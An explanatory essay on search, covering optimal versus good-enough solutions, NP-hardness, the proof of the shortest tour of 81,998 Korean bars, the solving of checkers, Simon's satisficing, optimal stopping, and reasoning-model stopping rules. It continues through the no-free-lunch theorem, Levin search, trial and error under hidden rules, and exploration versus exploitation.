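The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, has separate tracks for programs that guarantee the best plan and programs that do not. Its 2023 classical contest had three tracks (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*). Programs in the optimal track have to find a plan of minimum cost. Those in the satisficing track look for as good a plan as they can, without having to prove that it is the best. Those in the agile track try to find any plan as quickly as possible. The competition kept the same three tracks in its 2026 contest for problems with numerical quantities.

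Results on Gripper show why ranking optimal and satisficing planners together would make little sense. Helmert and Röger report that two leading optimal planners could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard Gripper problems within reasonable limits of time and memory. Satisficing planners solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. The optimal planners' sophisticated estimates helped little even on the 8 solved problems, because a breadth-first search, which tries all one-step plans, then all two-step plans and so on, solved the same 8 quickly.

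In the most recent long-term comparison, *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran distinguished planners from past competitions on modern computers and found steady progress over 28 years. They counted how many problems each planner solved within fixed time and memory limits, regardless of the quality of its plans. This let them include planners from before the competition had separate tracks, but their result does not show whether optimal planning, which requires proof that a plan is the best, has improved at the same rate.

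### What NP-hardness means

Gripper becomes easy once a program uses the problem's symmetry. For many other problems, including the delivery driver's, nobody has found a shortcut that always works, and there may not be one.

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. For a problem of size 50, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check a proposed proof of "yes". "Is there a route shorter than 40 km?" is in NP because anyone can check a proposed route by adding up its distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that none exists. Whether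 one exists is the P versus NP question, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

Checking that an answer is good can be easy even when checking that it is the best is very hard. A 39 km route proves that a route shorter than 40 km exists. If there is no such route, nobody knows of a comparably short proof that would work for every map.

NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst case. It does not rule out solving a particular large problem, or finding very good answers to most problems quickly. Newspapers often miss this. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities. The claim would be true only if the laptop had to check every route in turn.

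### A walk to 81,998 bars

On December 10, 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo sent a table of walking times between 81,998 South Korean bars to Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University in Denmark. Helsgaun's program, LKH, uses a sophisticated form of hill climbing that improves a tour by exchanging some of its links for others. According to Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, within an hour of receiving the table he had a tour that would take 15,399,990 seconds to walk. The next day he merged 47 tours to produce one of 15,386,177 seconds, or just over 178 days. The first tour was less than four hours longer, a difference of 0.09%.

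The second tour was the shortest possible, but nobody could be sure of that until March 2025. The whole project took about three months and used roughly 44 years of processor time, spread across many processors. Almost all of the three months came after Helsgaun found the best tour.

The researchers could not check all of the about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours one by one, so they needed a lower bound that matched the length of Helsgaun's tour.

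Suppose there are six towns, three on each of two islands. Towns on the same island are 1 km apart, and every link between the islands is 10 km long. Any tour uses two links at each town, which makes six links in total. If this were the only rule, the shortest choice would be a triangle of links on each island, with a total length of 6 km. The two triangles don't form a tour, but every tour follows the same rule, so no tour can be shorter than 6 km.

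Every tour also has to cross between the islands at least twice. With this rule added, the shortest choice of links has two crossings and four short links, totalling 24 km. A driver who visits the three towns on one island, crosses, visits the three on the other and returns also travels 24 km. No tour can be shorter, so there is no need to measure the others.

The Waterloo researchers used a program called Concorde to apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Concorde can also use fractions of a link, which makes the lower bound much easier to calculate. The researchers kept adding rules that every tour obeys, and each useful rule raised the bound. To close the remaining gap, they used branch and bound. They divided the tours into groups, for example those that use a particular link and those that do not, calculated a bound for each group, and divided again where necessary, which produced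 2,121 subproblems. Helsgaun's tour made the work easier by giving the program an excellent record to compare each group with from the start.

The number of stops is a poor guide to how much computation such a proof takes. The researchers' 2018 proof for a tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time and 557,271 subproblems, although that tour had far fewer stops than the Korean one. For the Korean tour, they spent more effort on raising the bound before dividing the tours, and on choosing each division carefully. They acknowledge that they may also have been lucky with this set of bars.

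A lower bound is useful even if it never reaches the length of the best known tour. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a lower bound, calculated in 2007, for a tour of 1.9 million cities and towns around the world. The bound shows that Helsgaun's best tour, which nobody has proved optimal, is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible.

### Champion play and perfect play in checkers

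Checkers shows the same difference between playing well and proving that no better play is possible. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) describes both. Schaeffer's team began building the program Chinook in 1989 to challenge the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly beat Chinook in 1992 and withdrew from a rematch in 1994 because of illness. By 1996, Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

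Chinook looked ahead from the current position and estimated how good the resulting positions were, as chess programs do. Its estimates only had to be good enough to beat its opponents. Schaeffer's team did not settle whether a perfect player could beat it until 2007, when they proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The work took 18 years, including a break of about five years when the remaining problem was too big for their computers.

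They worked on the proof from both ends of the game. Working backwards, they calculated the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They started with one-piece positions, which are wins for the piece's owner. From a two-piece position, play eventually leads either to a capture, which leaves a position with a known result, or to a repetition, which is a draw. They continued in this way up to ten pieces. Working forwards from the start, they searched roughly 100 trillion positions until the lines of play reached positions whose results they knew.

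Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, so the team dealt with only about three in every ten million. They could ignore the rest because a proof does not need to cover every move by both sides. They could show that Black, who moves first, can at least draw by finding one safe opening move and covering all of White's replies to it. Showing that Black cannot force a win required covering all of Black's opening moves, but only one good reply to each. They also used Chinook's estimates to decide which positions to work on first, which reduced the computation needed without weakening the proof.

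The proof provides a strategy that never loses, but it does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent makes a mistake. To show that, the team would have needed the correct result for many more positions. A table of every position in the game would have been far too large to store.

### When the guarantee is worth its price

Checkers grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, so the proof did not change anyone's expectations. But playing more games could never have shown that neither player can force a win. A guarantee is most valuable when someone needs to show that there is no solution, or no better one.

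Suppose the owner of the bicycle lock has tried all 366 birthdays without success. The combination may be something else, or the lock may be jammed. If the owner carefully tries all 10,000 combinations and none works, the lock must be faulty. Similarly, an engineer testing a railway signalling system wants to know that no sequence of signals can send two trains onto the same stretch of track. A selective search that finds no such sequence is reassuring, but it may have missed one. The engineer needs a search that covers every possibility, or a proof that any it skips are safe.

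Proving that a solution is the best can also be worth the cost when a small saving recurs. A company that spends £100 million a year on fuel could save about £1 million a year if its routes are 1% longer than necessary. But if a lower bound already shows that the routes are within 0.05% of the best, the company could save at most about £50,000 a year, and further searching may cost more than that.

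Researchers who design heuristics also use proofs to learn how far their programs' answers are from the best ones. LKH found the shortest tour of the Korean bars in about a day, but no one knew it was the shortest until the proof was complete.

The guarantee applies only to the problem as the researchers stated it. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael warned that an investigator must first make sure that the mathematical model adequately represents the real problem. The Korean tour is the shortest according to estimated walking times, and is just under four hours shorter than the tour Helsgaun found in the first hour. Walking 1% more slowly than estimated would add almost two days to it.

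## When is it right to stop at a good-enough answer?

Whether to stop at a good-enough answer depends on how much the answer is likely to improve with further search and how much time or computation that search would take. The searcher usually has to estimate both. For example, someone waiting to walk the tour of Korean bars would have finished sooner by setting off with Helsgaun's first tour than by waiting a day for one less than four hours shorter.

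### Satisficing

Economists traditionally assumed that a rational person knows all the options, can work out where each one leads, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon found no evidence that people do these calculations in situations of any complexity. He estimated that the next eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can go about 10²⁴ ways. In experiments with two such positions, he cut the lines of play to fewer than 100 by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

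In Simon's alternative, the searcher sets a standard, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that meets it. The level rises when the searcher finds good options easily and falls when they are scarce, so a searcher who starts out too demanding will eventually settle for something. A more persistent searcher may look for new kinds of option before lowering the standard.

In a 1956 companion paper, Simon called this behaviour "satisficing". He imagined an animal that wanders among scattered heaps of food, can see a few steps ahead, and goes to the first food it sees. Its chance of survival depends on how plentiful the food is, how far it can see and how long it can go without eating. It does not need to plan the best route between the heaps.

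One of the 1955 paper's examples is a person selling a house who would be satisfied with $15,000. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answered this objection by noting that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. The seller then cannot simply choose the highest offer and needs a rule for when to accept.

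### Where to set the level

Suppose the seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and each week of waiting costs £500. The arithmetic is simpler on a scale where the lowest possible offer is 0 and the highest is 1, so a week of waiting costs 0.005.

Say the best offer so far is z, and it remains open. The next offer, X, helps only if it is higher than z, and then the gain is X − z. Waiting one more week is worth exactly what it costs when

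c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of a trial and E is the average over the possible values of X. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) calls the solution z the reservation price. His full version also allows for interest on delayed rewards.

The next offer beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the average gain is (1 − z)/2. The right side of the equation is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to 0.005 gives (1 − z)² = 0.01, so z is 0.9. The seller should accept the first offer of £290,000 or more.

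One offer in ten is that high, so the sale takes ten weeks on average, at a cost of 0.05. The accepted offer averages 0.95, for a net value of 0.90. A seller who collected 100 offers and took the highest could expect about 0.99, but waiting would cost 0.50, leaving 0.49. Even the best fixed number of offers, 13, leaves only 0.86, because the seller keeps waiting after an excellent early offer and stops after 13 even if all of them were poor.

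The equation accounts for only the next offer, which is enough when the offers are independent and all come from the same distribution. Another week is worth its cost until the best offer so far rises above z, and never after that, because the best offer so far cannot fall.

The optimal rule here is satisficing, which means setting a standard and accepting the first offer that meets it. The economist George Stigler used similar reasoning in 1961 to explain how people shop for second-hand cars. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". Simon had himself worked out the best acceptance price for the house. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and continuing optimally.

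For example, suppose the seller must sell within three weeks and waiting is free. In the last week they have to accept any offer, and will get 0.5 on average. So in the second week they should refuse any offer below 0.5, which raises their expected price to 0.625, and in the first week they should refuse any offer below 0.625.

Simon objected that sellers rarely know enough to do this. They would need the probabilities of all future offers, and people generally don't know what further search will cost them. Instead, a seller starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers that come in. Simon thought this might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs included. But it might not be, because a price that depends only on how often good offers arrive doesn't reflect whether waiting a week costs £500 or £5,000.

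The seller can be some way off the best level without losing much, as the same calculation shows for other levels:

| Lowest offer accepted | Average number of offers | Average accepted offer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.495 |

Any level between 0.80 and 0.95 comes within 0.025 of the best result. Closer to £300,000, small increases in the level lower the result sharply, and a seller who holds out for exactly that price will never sell. In this example, a satisficer with a roughly sensible standard does almost as well as an optimiser and far better than a perfectionist.

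Researchers have used the same threshold to reduce the number of answers a language model has to write. A common method has the model write a fixed number of answers to a request, scores them with a second model, and returns the best. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) instead stop when an answer's score passes a threshold. They estimate the threshold as the scores come in, because they don't know the distribution of scores beforehand. On two sets of chatbot requests, this matched the fixed-number method's scores with 15–35% fewer answers on average.

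### What to try first

Sometimes any solution will do, and the searcher only has to choose the order in which to look. In 1975 Simon and the statistician Joseph Kadane studied this problem using the example of treasure that may be buried at several sites. If the sites are independent and can be dug in any order, the plan that takes the least effort on average starts with the site that has the highest probability of treasure per unit of effort.

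Suppose the first site has a 0.5 probability of containing treasure and costs 10 to dig, and the second has a 0.2 probability and costs 2. The probability per unit of cost is 0.05 for the first site and 0.1 for the second, so the digger should start with the second, even though it is less likely to contain treasure. The digger then has to go on to the first site 80% of the time, so the average cost is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10. The average cost in the reverse order is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11. The chance of finding treasure is 60% in either order.

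Swapping two neighbouring sites in the order shows why the rule works for any number of sites. Digging site 1 and then site 2 costs c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ on average, and the other order costs c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The first total is smaller exactly when p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂. If a site comes just before one with a higher ratio, swapping them saves money on average, so the cheapest order must run from the highest ratio to the lowest. Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search*, proved a more general result that also covers a single treasure hidden in one of several places.

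The rule can fail when the digger has to remove one layer to reach another. *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, by Geiger and Barnett, gives an example with eight layers. The top layer of one site costs 10 to dig and has only a 10% chance of revealing treasure, the worst ratio of the eight. But 80% of the time it opens the way to a layer that costs 1 and has an 80% chance. Together the two layers cost 10.8 on average and have a 74% chance of success, and the best plan starts with that top layer. The paper's algorithm finds such plans by repeatedly merging the layer with the best ratio into the one above it.

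When the rewards differ, Weitzman's threshold also determines the order of search. The searcher calculates z for each option, tries the option with the highest z first, and stops when the best result so far exceeds every remaining z. When all the rewards are the same, this reduces to Simon and Kadane's rule.

The project to try first can be the one with the lower expected value. Weitzman describes an organisation that wants a cheaper production process and will use only one of two possible technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 0.2 probability of saving 240, but will otherwise save nothing. On its own, alpha has an expected net value of 62.5, compared with 28 for omega. But if we ignore the interest that Weitzman included, z is 70 for alpha and 140 for omega, so the organisation should develop omega first. This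 gives it an average net saving of 78, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha. Starting with omega is better because the organisation needn't pay for alpha if omega succeeds, whereas omega would still be worth trying whatever alpha saved.

### Counting the cost of computation

An optimal search such as A* returns the path with the best score, but that score leaves out the time spent finding the path. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 1988) gives the example of a general who must choose one of two colonels to draw up a battle plan. One promises a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky one in under three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly prefer the first, but when time is short, the second colonel may be the better choice. If the quality of a solution includes the effort of finding it, a satisficing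 answer can be the optimal one.

Hansson and Mayer also argue that no search can guarantee the best answer in this wider sense. If every step of computation counts against the answer, the ideal program would examine only the situations on the path it returns. But a program that examined only those could not rule out a better path. This is why A* had to expand A in the earlier example, even though the best route went through B.

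This rules out a guarantee for each individual problem, but a rule can still be the best on average. The house seller's threshold is one such rule, although about 4% of sellers who use it will wait more than 30 weeks.

Programmers often can't tell in advance how much time a program will have. In the 1980s the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can give an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and tends to give a better one the longer it runs. Hill climbing with restarts is a simple example, if the program keeps its best result so far. Weighted A* can become one too, by returning a path quickly and then searching for better ones.

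Some procedures must be given a time limit at the start and produce nothing useful if interrupted. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn these into anytime algorithms by running them repeatedly, doubling the limit each time. If the limits are 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes and the program is interrupted just before 15 minutes have passed, it loses the 8-minute run but still has the result of the 4-minute one. Once the first run is complete, the last finished run always accounts for more than a quarter of the elapsed time.

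Measuring how an algorithm's answers improve with time can help a user decide when to stop it. The user should let it run as long as the expected improvement outweighs the delay. Hansson and Mayer tried a related method on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Their imaginary user was equally happy with a 20-move solution after eight minutes and a 93-move solution after four. A statistical model predicted how many moves ahead the program should look to suit this user. Across puzzles of different difficulty, its choice was the best one 88.3% of the time, and its worst choices reduced the user's satisfaction by less than 0.1%. The puzzle is small and the program was simple, so such predictions may be much more difficult for harder problems.

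### Deciding how long to decide

Working out when to stop also takes time. The house seller could spend an evening calculating z, but should first decide whether the calculation is worth an evening, and before that, how carefully to make that decision. If every decision needs an earlier decision about how much thought to give it, the seller can never begin. This is the regress objection to treating satisficing as optimisation with search costs included.

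Satisficing in Simon's original form avoids the regress because the seller's aspiration level comes from habit and past experience rather than calculation. However, nothing ensures that the level is a good one.

Another reply is that the decisions usually matter less at each stage. If the seller has guessed a level of 0.85, correcting it to 0.90 would gain only about £830, so paying an adviser £1,000 to do the calculation would be a mistake. A rough guess about whether to hire the adviser is then good enough. This does not always work, because a seller who has guessed 0.99 would gain about £40,000 from the same advice but may not realise it.

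AI researchers call reasoning about what to compute next metareasoning, and they usually limit it to one level of estimates that take little computation. A chess program with only one legal move can play it without searching. If it has two promising moves, it can estimate whether looking further ahead is likely to change its choice, and how much better the new move would be. These estimates may be wrong, but the program does not reason about how long to spend on them.

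In 1995, Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging whole programs instead of individual decisions, in a theory called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better on average across a given range of situations. A slow answer counts for less if the delay does harm. A bounded optimal program might follow a fixed rule instead of calculating how long to spend on each decision, if any more careful rule would take too long to apply.

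This moves the problem to the designer, who has to decide how long to spend looking for the best program. But the designer does this search only once, while the program may run millions of times. Finding a bounded optimal program is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine once the problems are complex enough. The doubling method fits this standard well, because a machine four times as fast makes up for the time the method wastes.

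### When should a reasoning model stop?

Reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, often continue after reaching the correct answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reached the answer to a mathematics problem in 500 tokens (word fragments) and then wrote another 452. In all three models examined, more than half of the responses contained substantial unnecessary steps.

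The paper also tests a search that follows several possible chains at once and keeps those to which the model gives the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. The paper concludes that the models can already identify when to stop. However, the shorter responses came from a search over several chains, and the token count excludes the dropped chains. The experiment shows that good short chains exist, which is useful for training, but a model writing a single chain may still miss them.

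Stopping early would also improve accuracy if models often changed correct answers to wrong ones as they continued. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested this in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* by comparing the answer a model would give if stopped with the answer it would give if it continued. They found 379 points at which a small model working on mathematics problems already had the correct answer, and continued from each one four times. Continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

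When Zhou and colleagues followed the same reasoning chains over time, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for this model, even though average accuracy among the unfinished chains fell as they got longer. They point out that easy problems tend to finish early, which leaves the hard ones. Earlier evidence had made long reasoning look more harmful because it relied on the falling average among unfinished chains.

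The current answer can also be a poor guide to whether to continue. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a false remark that the model had made an error and that a different answer was correct. The model was right 32.2% of the time if they stopped it immediately afterwards, and 93.6% of the time if they let it continue.

One experiment measured how much stopping could help by replaying chains with a rule that knew the correct answers and stopped each chain at its best point. The rule raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.5 for a larger one, but used 39% fewer tokens. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and much larger models may behave differently.

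Stopping rules without access to the correct answers did much worse. One stopped when successive answers agreed, which cut the smallest model's token use by 42% but reduced its accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a user who can easily check answers and try again, but not for one who has to rely on the first answer.

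## How can a search proceed when little is known about the problem?

Trial and error can work when different kinds of knowledge are missing, but the methods differ, as do the time and risk involved. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a bicycle lock still knows a lot about the problem. There are 10,000 combinations, the right one will open the lock, and turning a dial changes one digit. The owner lacks only a clue to which combination is right. A chemist looking for a safe drug may not know what rules the compound must obey, and may learn of one only when a volunteer gets a headache. A person driving a car for the first time has to learn what the controls do by using them.

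### The no-free-lunch theorem

No search method is best in general, so a searcher who knows little about a problem cannot rely on one. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) considered methods that choose each candidate using only the scores of those already tested, such as hill climbing, simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms. They proved that all such methods perform equally well on average if every possible way of scoring the candidates is equally likely. The theorem assumes finite numbers of candidates and possible scores, and does not count repeated tests.

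Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem like this, for any two methods a and b:

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

The sum runs over every problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores from the first m tests of method a, and c turns that list into a measure of performance, such as the best score so far. δ is 1 if the measure equals k and 0 otherwise. So each side counts the problems on which its method achieves performance k, and the two counts are always equal.

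Suppose a village has four plots of land in a row, each either wet or dry underground. There are 16 possible patterns. Two well-diggers both start with plot 1. The first digger then tries plot 2 if plot 1 is wet and plot 4 if it is dry. The second digger does the opposite. The table shows how often each finds water with the second hole.

| Patterns | Number | First digger | Second digger |
|---|---|---|---|
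| All | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Ground changes between wet and dry at most once along the row | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Ground changes more than once | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The diggers do equally well over all 16 patterns. Half the patterns with a wet plot 1 also have a wet plot 2, and half have a wet plot 4, so the first hole gives no information about the other plots. The same is true after any number of holes, which is why the theorem holds.

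In real ground, water under one plot makes water under the next more likely, so the first digger will usually win. According to Igel and Toussaint, a set of equally likely problems produces a tie if and only if every way of shuffling the scores among the candidates gives another problem in the set. The eight patterns in the table's middle row fail this condition, because swapping plots 2 and 3 turns wet-wet-dry-dry into wet-dry-wet-dry, which is not one of the eight. A lock with a random combination meets the condition, so every order of trying the combinations takes 5,000.5 attempts on average.

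Few sets of problems meet the condition. With four plots, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets do. Igel and Toussaint also show that a set does not meet the condition if neighbouring candidates never differ by the largest possible amount, or if no problem has the largest possible number of local optima. Most practical problems probably have at least one of these properties.

*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) describes a common objection to applying the theorem, which is that most of the functions it averages over would never arise in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert replies that the theorem was never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely, and that showing they are not does not by itself justify a particular method. On realistic ground, for example, the second well-digger no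 longer ties but does worse. A method does well if it fits the problems it is used on, so justifying a method requires a reason to expect that fit.

The theorem also excludes methods that use the problem's internal structure. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, for example, because it evaluates unfinished solutions.

### Can experience supply the missing guide?

A well-digger who has worked in 100 villages might notice that water usually lies in continuous stretches. But this helps in the next village only if that village resembles the others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to learning from one problem to the next. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, past problems provide no information about the next one.

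One example is an unknown function that turns whole numbers from 0 to 18 into numbers in the same range. It is observed to turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. The guess depends on a preference for simple rules, and that preference does not come from the observations.

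Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a preference for short programs, with length measured relative to the information the learner already has. They prove that a method can predict better than this one only to the extent that the competing method already contains information about the data. Wolpert had objected that an earlier attempt to answer the theorem with the same branch of mathematics simply assumed a particular distribution of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the starting preference must come from outside the data, but they disagree with him about whether this makes it arbitrary.

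### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that relies on the same preference. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with a choice between two programs. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either produces an answer that passes the test. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program would take alone.

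Levin's search does this with every possible program. It gives a program that is l bits long a share 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The programs are written in a code in which none is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one. If a program needs time t to produce a solution and have it checked, the search finds that solution within about

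2ˡ × t

For a program that takes one second, this is about 12 days if the program is 20 bits long and about 35,000 years if it is 40 bits long. Forty bits is enough for only five characters of ordinary text. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time doubles the wait, so the search would find a 30-bit program that takes one second about as soon as a 20-bit program that takes 17 minutes.

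An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version of Levin search that works in rounds. Each round doubles the total time and runs each sufficiently short program for its share of that time, which increases the running time by only a small further factor.

Levin's search is optimal in the sense that the factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem. If a 40-bit program solves a family of problems, the search takes about a trillion times as long as that program, whatever the problem's size. If P equals NP, Levin's search is already a fast method, by the theoretical definition, for finding a delivery route under 40 km whenever one exists, although a factor of a trillion would make it useless in practice.

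The method also needs a quick way to check each answer because, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out, an arbitrary program can output anything. The search can look for a route under 40 km, but not for the shortest route unless there is a quick way to check that no route is shorter. If chance affects the result, a program may succeed by luck. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts the search to such tasks, in which the same program may take a different number of steps each time it runs.

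This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because Levin's search favours problems with short solution programs, though other preferences are possible. In *The New AI*, the factor is 1/P(p), where P(p) is the probability that the searcher initially gives to the successful program p. A searcher who gives the right kind of program a high probability can therefore find it much sooner.

*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) uses a language model's probabilities in a related method called Levin tree search. The method builds solutions step by step and first expands the situations with the lowest ratio of path length to probability. The number of situations it expands before finding a solution is at most about the solution's length divided by its probability. If the model gives each correct step of a ten-step solution a probability of 0.9, the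 limit is about 29 situations. At 0.5 it is about 10,000, and at 0.1 it is 100 billion.

### Searching under hidden rules

Sometimes the searcher cannot read the rules that a solution must satisfy. Suppose a machine has 30 switches and starts only if their settings satisfy 100 hidden rules. Each rule requires at least one of several settings, such as "switch 1 on or switch 3 off". After each failed attempt, a numbered light identifies one broken rule, but not the settings that would satisfy it.

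Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012) introduced a mathematical model of searching with little knowledge of the problem in *On the Complexity of Trial and Error*. If an attempt breaks several rules, the searcher learns the number identifying only one of them, which may be the least helpful. Similarly, a chemist testing a compound learns from a volunteer's headache that something is wrong with it, but not which ingredient is to blame.

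For the switches, Bei and colleagues' method keeps a list for each rule of the settings that the rule might contain. Every list starts with all 60 settings, since each of the 30 switches can be on or off. Suppose the searcher turns every switch on and light 7 comes on, showing that rule 7 is broken. If rule 7 contained "switch 1 on", or any other "on" setting, the attempt would have satisfied it, so the searcher crosses all 30 "on" settings off the list for rule 7.

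The searcher then chooses an attempt that uses at least one setting from every list. If it fails, the searcher can cross at least one setting off the broken rule's list. There are 100 lists of 60 settings, so the search can fail at most 6,000 times. Trying every combination of switches could take more than a billion attempts.

The searcher may start the machine without ever learning the rules. Finding one combination that works can be much easier than identifying exactly which combinations satisfy the rules. Bei and colleagues proved that the latter can take about 2ⁿ attempts for n switches, which is more than a billion here.

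The method needs few attempts, but choosing each one can be hard. Finding settings that satisfy every list is an example of the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which is NP-hard. To measure how much difficulty the hidden rules add, Bei and colleagues let the searcher use a solver for the ordinary version of the problem without counting the solver's computation. This measure is reasonable when attempts cost much more than computation, as in drug testing.

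By this measure, hiding the rules makes SAT only moderately harder. The same is true of finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone, and of finding a stable matching, which pairs people so that no two would both prefer each other to their partners. With n people on each side and hidden preferences, finding a stable matching takes between roughly n² and n² log n attempts.

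Other problems become much harder. One is deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. Even with an instant solver for the ordinary version, no fast method exists for the hidden version unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Another is the subset-sum problem, in which the searcher has to choose numbers that add up to a target. If the n numbers are hidden, this takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, however much computation the searcher can do, and each failed attempt rules out little more than itself.

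### What an error message should contain

Ivanyos, Kulkarni and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Trial and Error for Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, studied how much more informative errors help when the searcher has no solver to call on. In the simplest version of the switch problem, each rule mentions only one switch, such as "switch 4 off", so anyone who could read the rules would solve it immediately. A searcher who sees only numbered lights may know only that rule 7 is "switch 2 on", "switch 5 on" or "switch 9 off". In general, choosing an attempt that fits many such lists is as hard as SAT.

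Arad, Bouland and colleagues (2016), in *On the complexity of probabilistic trials for hidden satisfiability problems*, considered feedback that identifies every broken rule. In the table, which combines the two papers' results, "hard" means that no fast method exists unless P equals NP.

| What a failed attempt reveals | One switch per rule | Two switches per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of one broken rule | Hard | Hard |
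| Its number, and whether it requires "on" or "off" | Hard | Hard |
| Its number, and which switches it mentions | Easy | Easy |
| Numbers of all broken rules | Easy | Easy |

Knowing where a fault is helps much more than knowing what kind it is. These results describe the worst case, in which the feedback may be as unhelpful as possible. Arad and colleagues note that a real system would more often reveal a broken rule at random. The searcher could then repeat the same attempt until it had probably revealed every rule it breaks, which makes the problem easy.

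Feedback about severity can also make a search much faster. *Solving Linear Programming with Constraints Unknown* (Bei, Chen and Zhang, 2013) gives the example of setting the power of several radio transmitters. Each signal has to be strong enough for its own receiver without drowning out the others, and the engineer may not know how strongly the transmitters interfere. If each failure reveals the most seriously broken limit, a fast method exists under mild conditions. If it may reveal any broken limit, regardless of severity, the number of attempts may grow exponentially with the number of transmitters. Much of this difficulty comes from cases with no solution, where the searcher has to establish that no setting works.

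### Exploration and exploitation

A searcher may also have to learn what its actions do. In reinforcement learning, a program observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward that may depend partly on chance. It searches by trial and error for a good way of behaving, using the rewards to judge what works. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.

The program has to balance exploration (trying actions to learn about them) with exploitation (using the action that seems best so far). Suppose a commuter chooses between two buses every day. Bus A is on time 60% of the time and bus B 80%, but the commuter doesn't know this. Regret is the expected loss compared with always choosing the best option. Here it is the expected number of extra late days, which grows by 0.2 for every day on bus A.

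One simple plan is to test each bus for a fixed number of days, then stay with the one that was on time more often, tossing a coin if they tie. Over 1,000 days, the expected regret is approximately:

| Days testing each bus | Chance of choosing A | Extra late days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80 |
| 20 | 8% | 19 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 12 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 20 |
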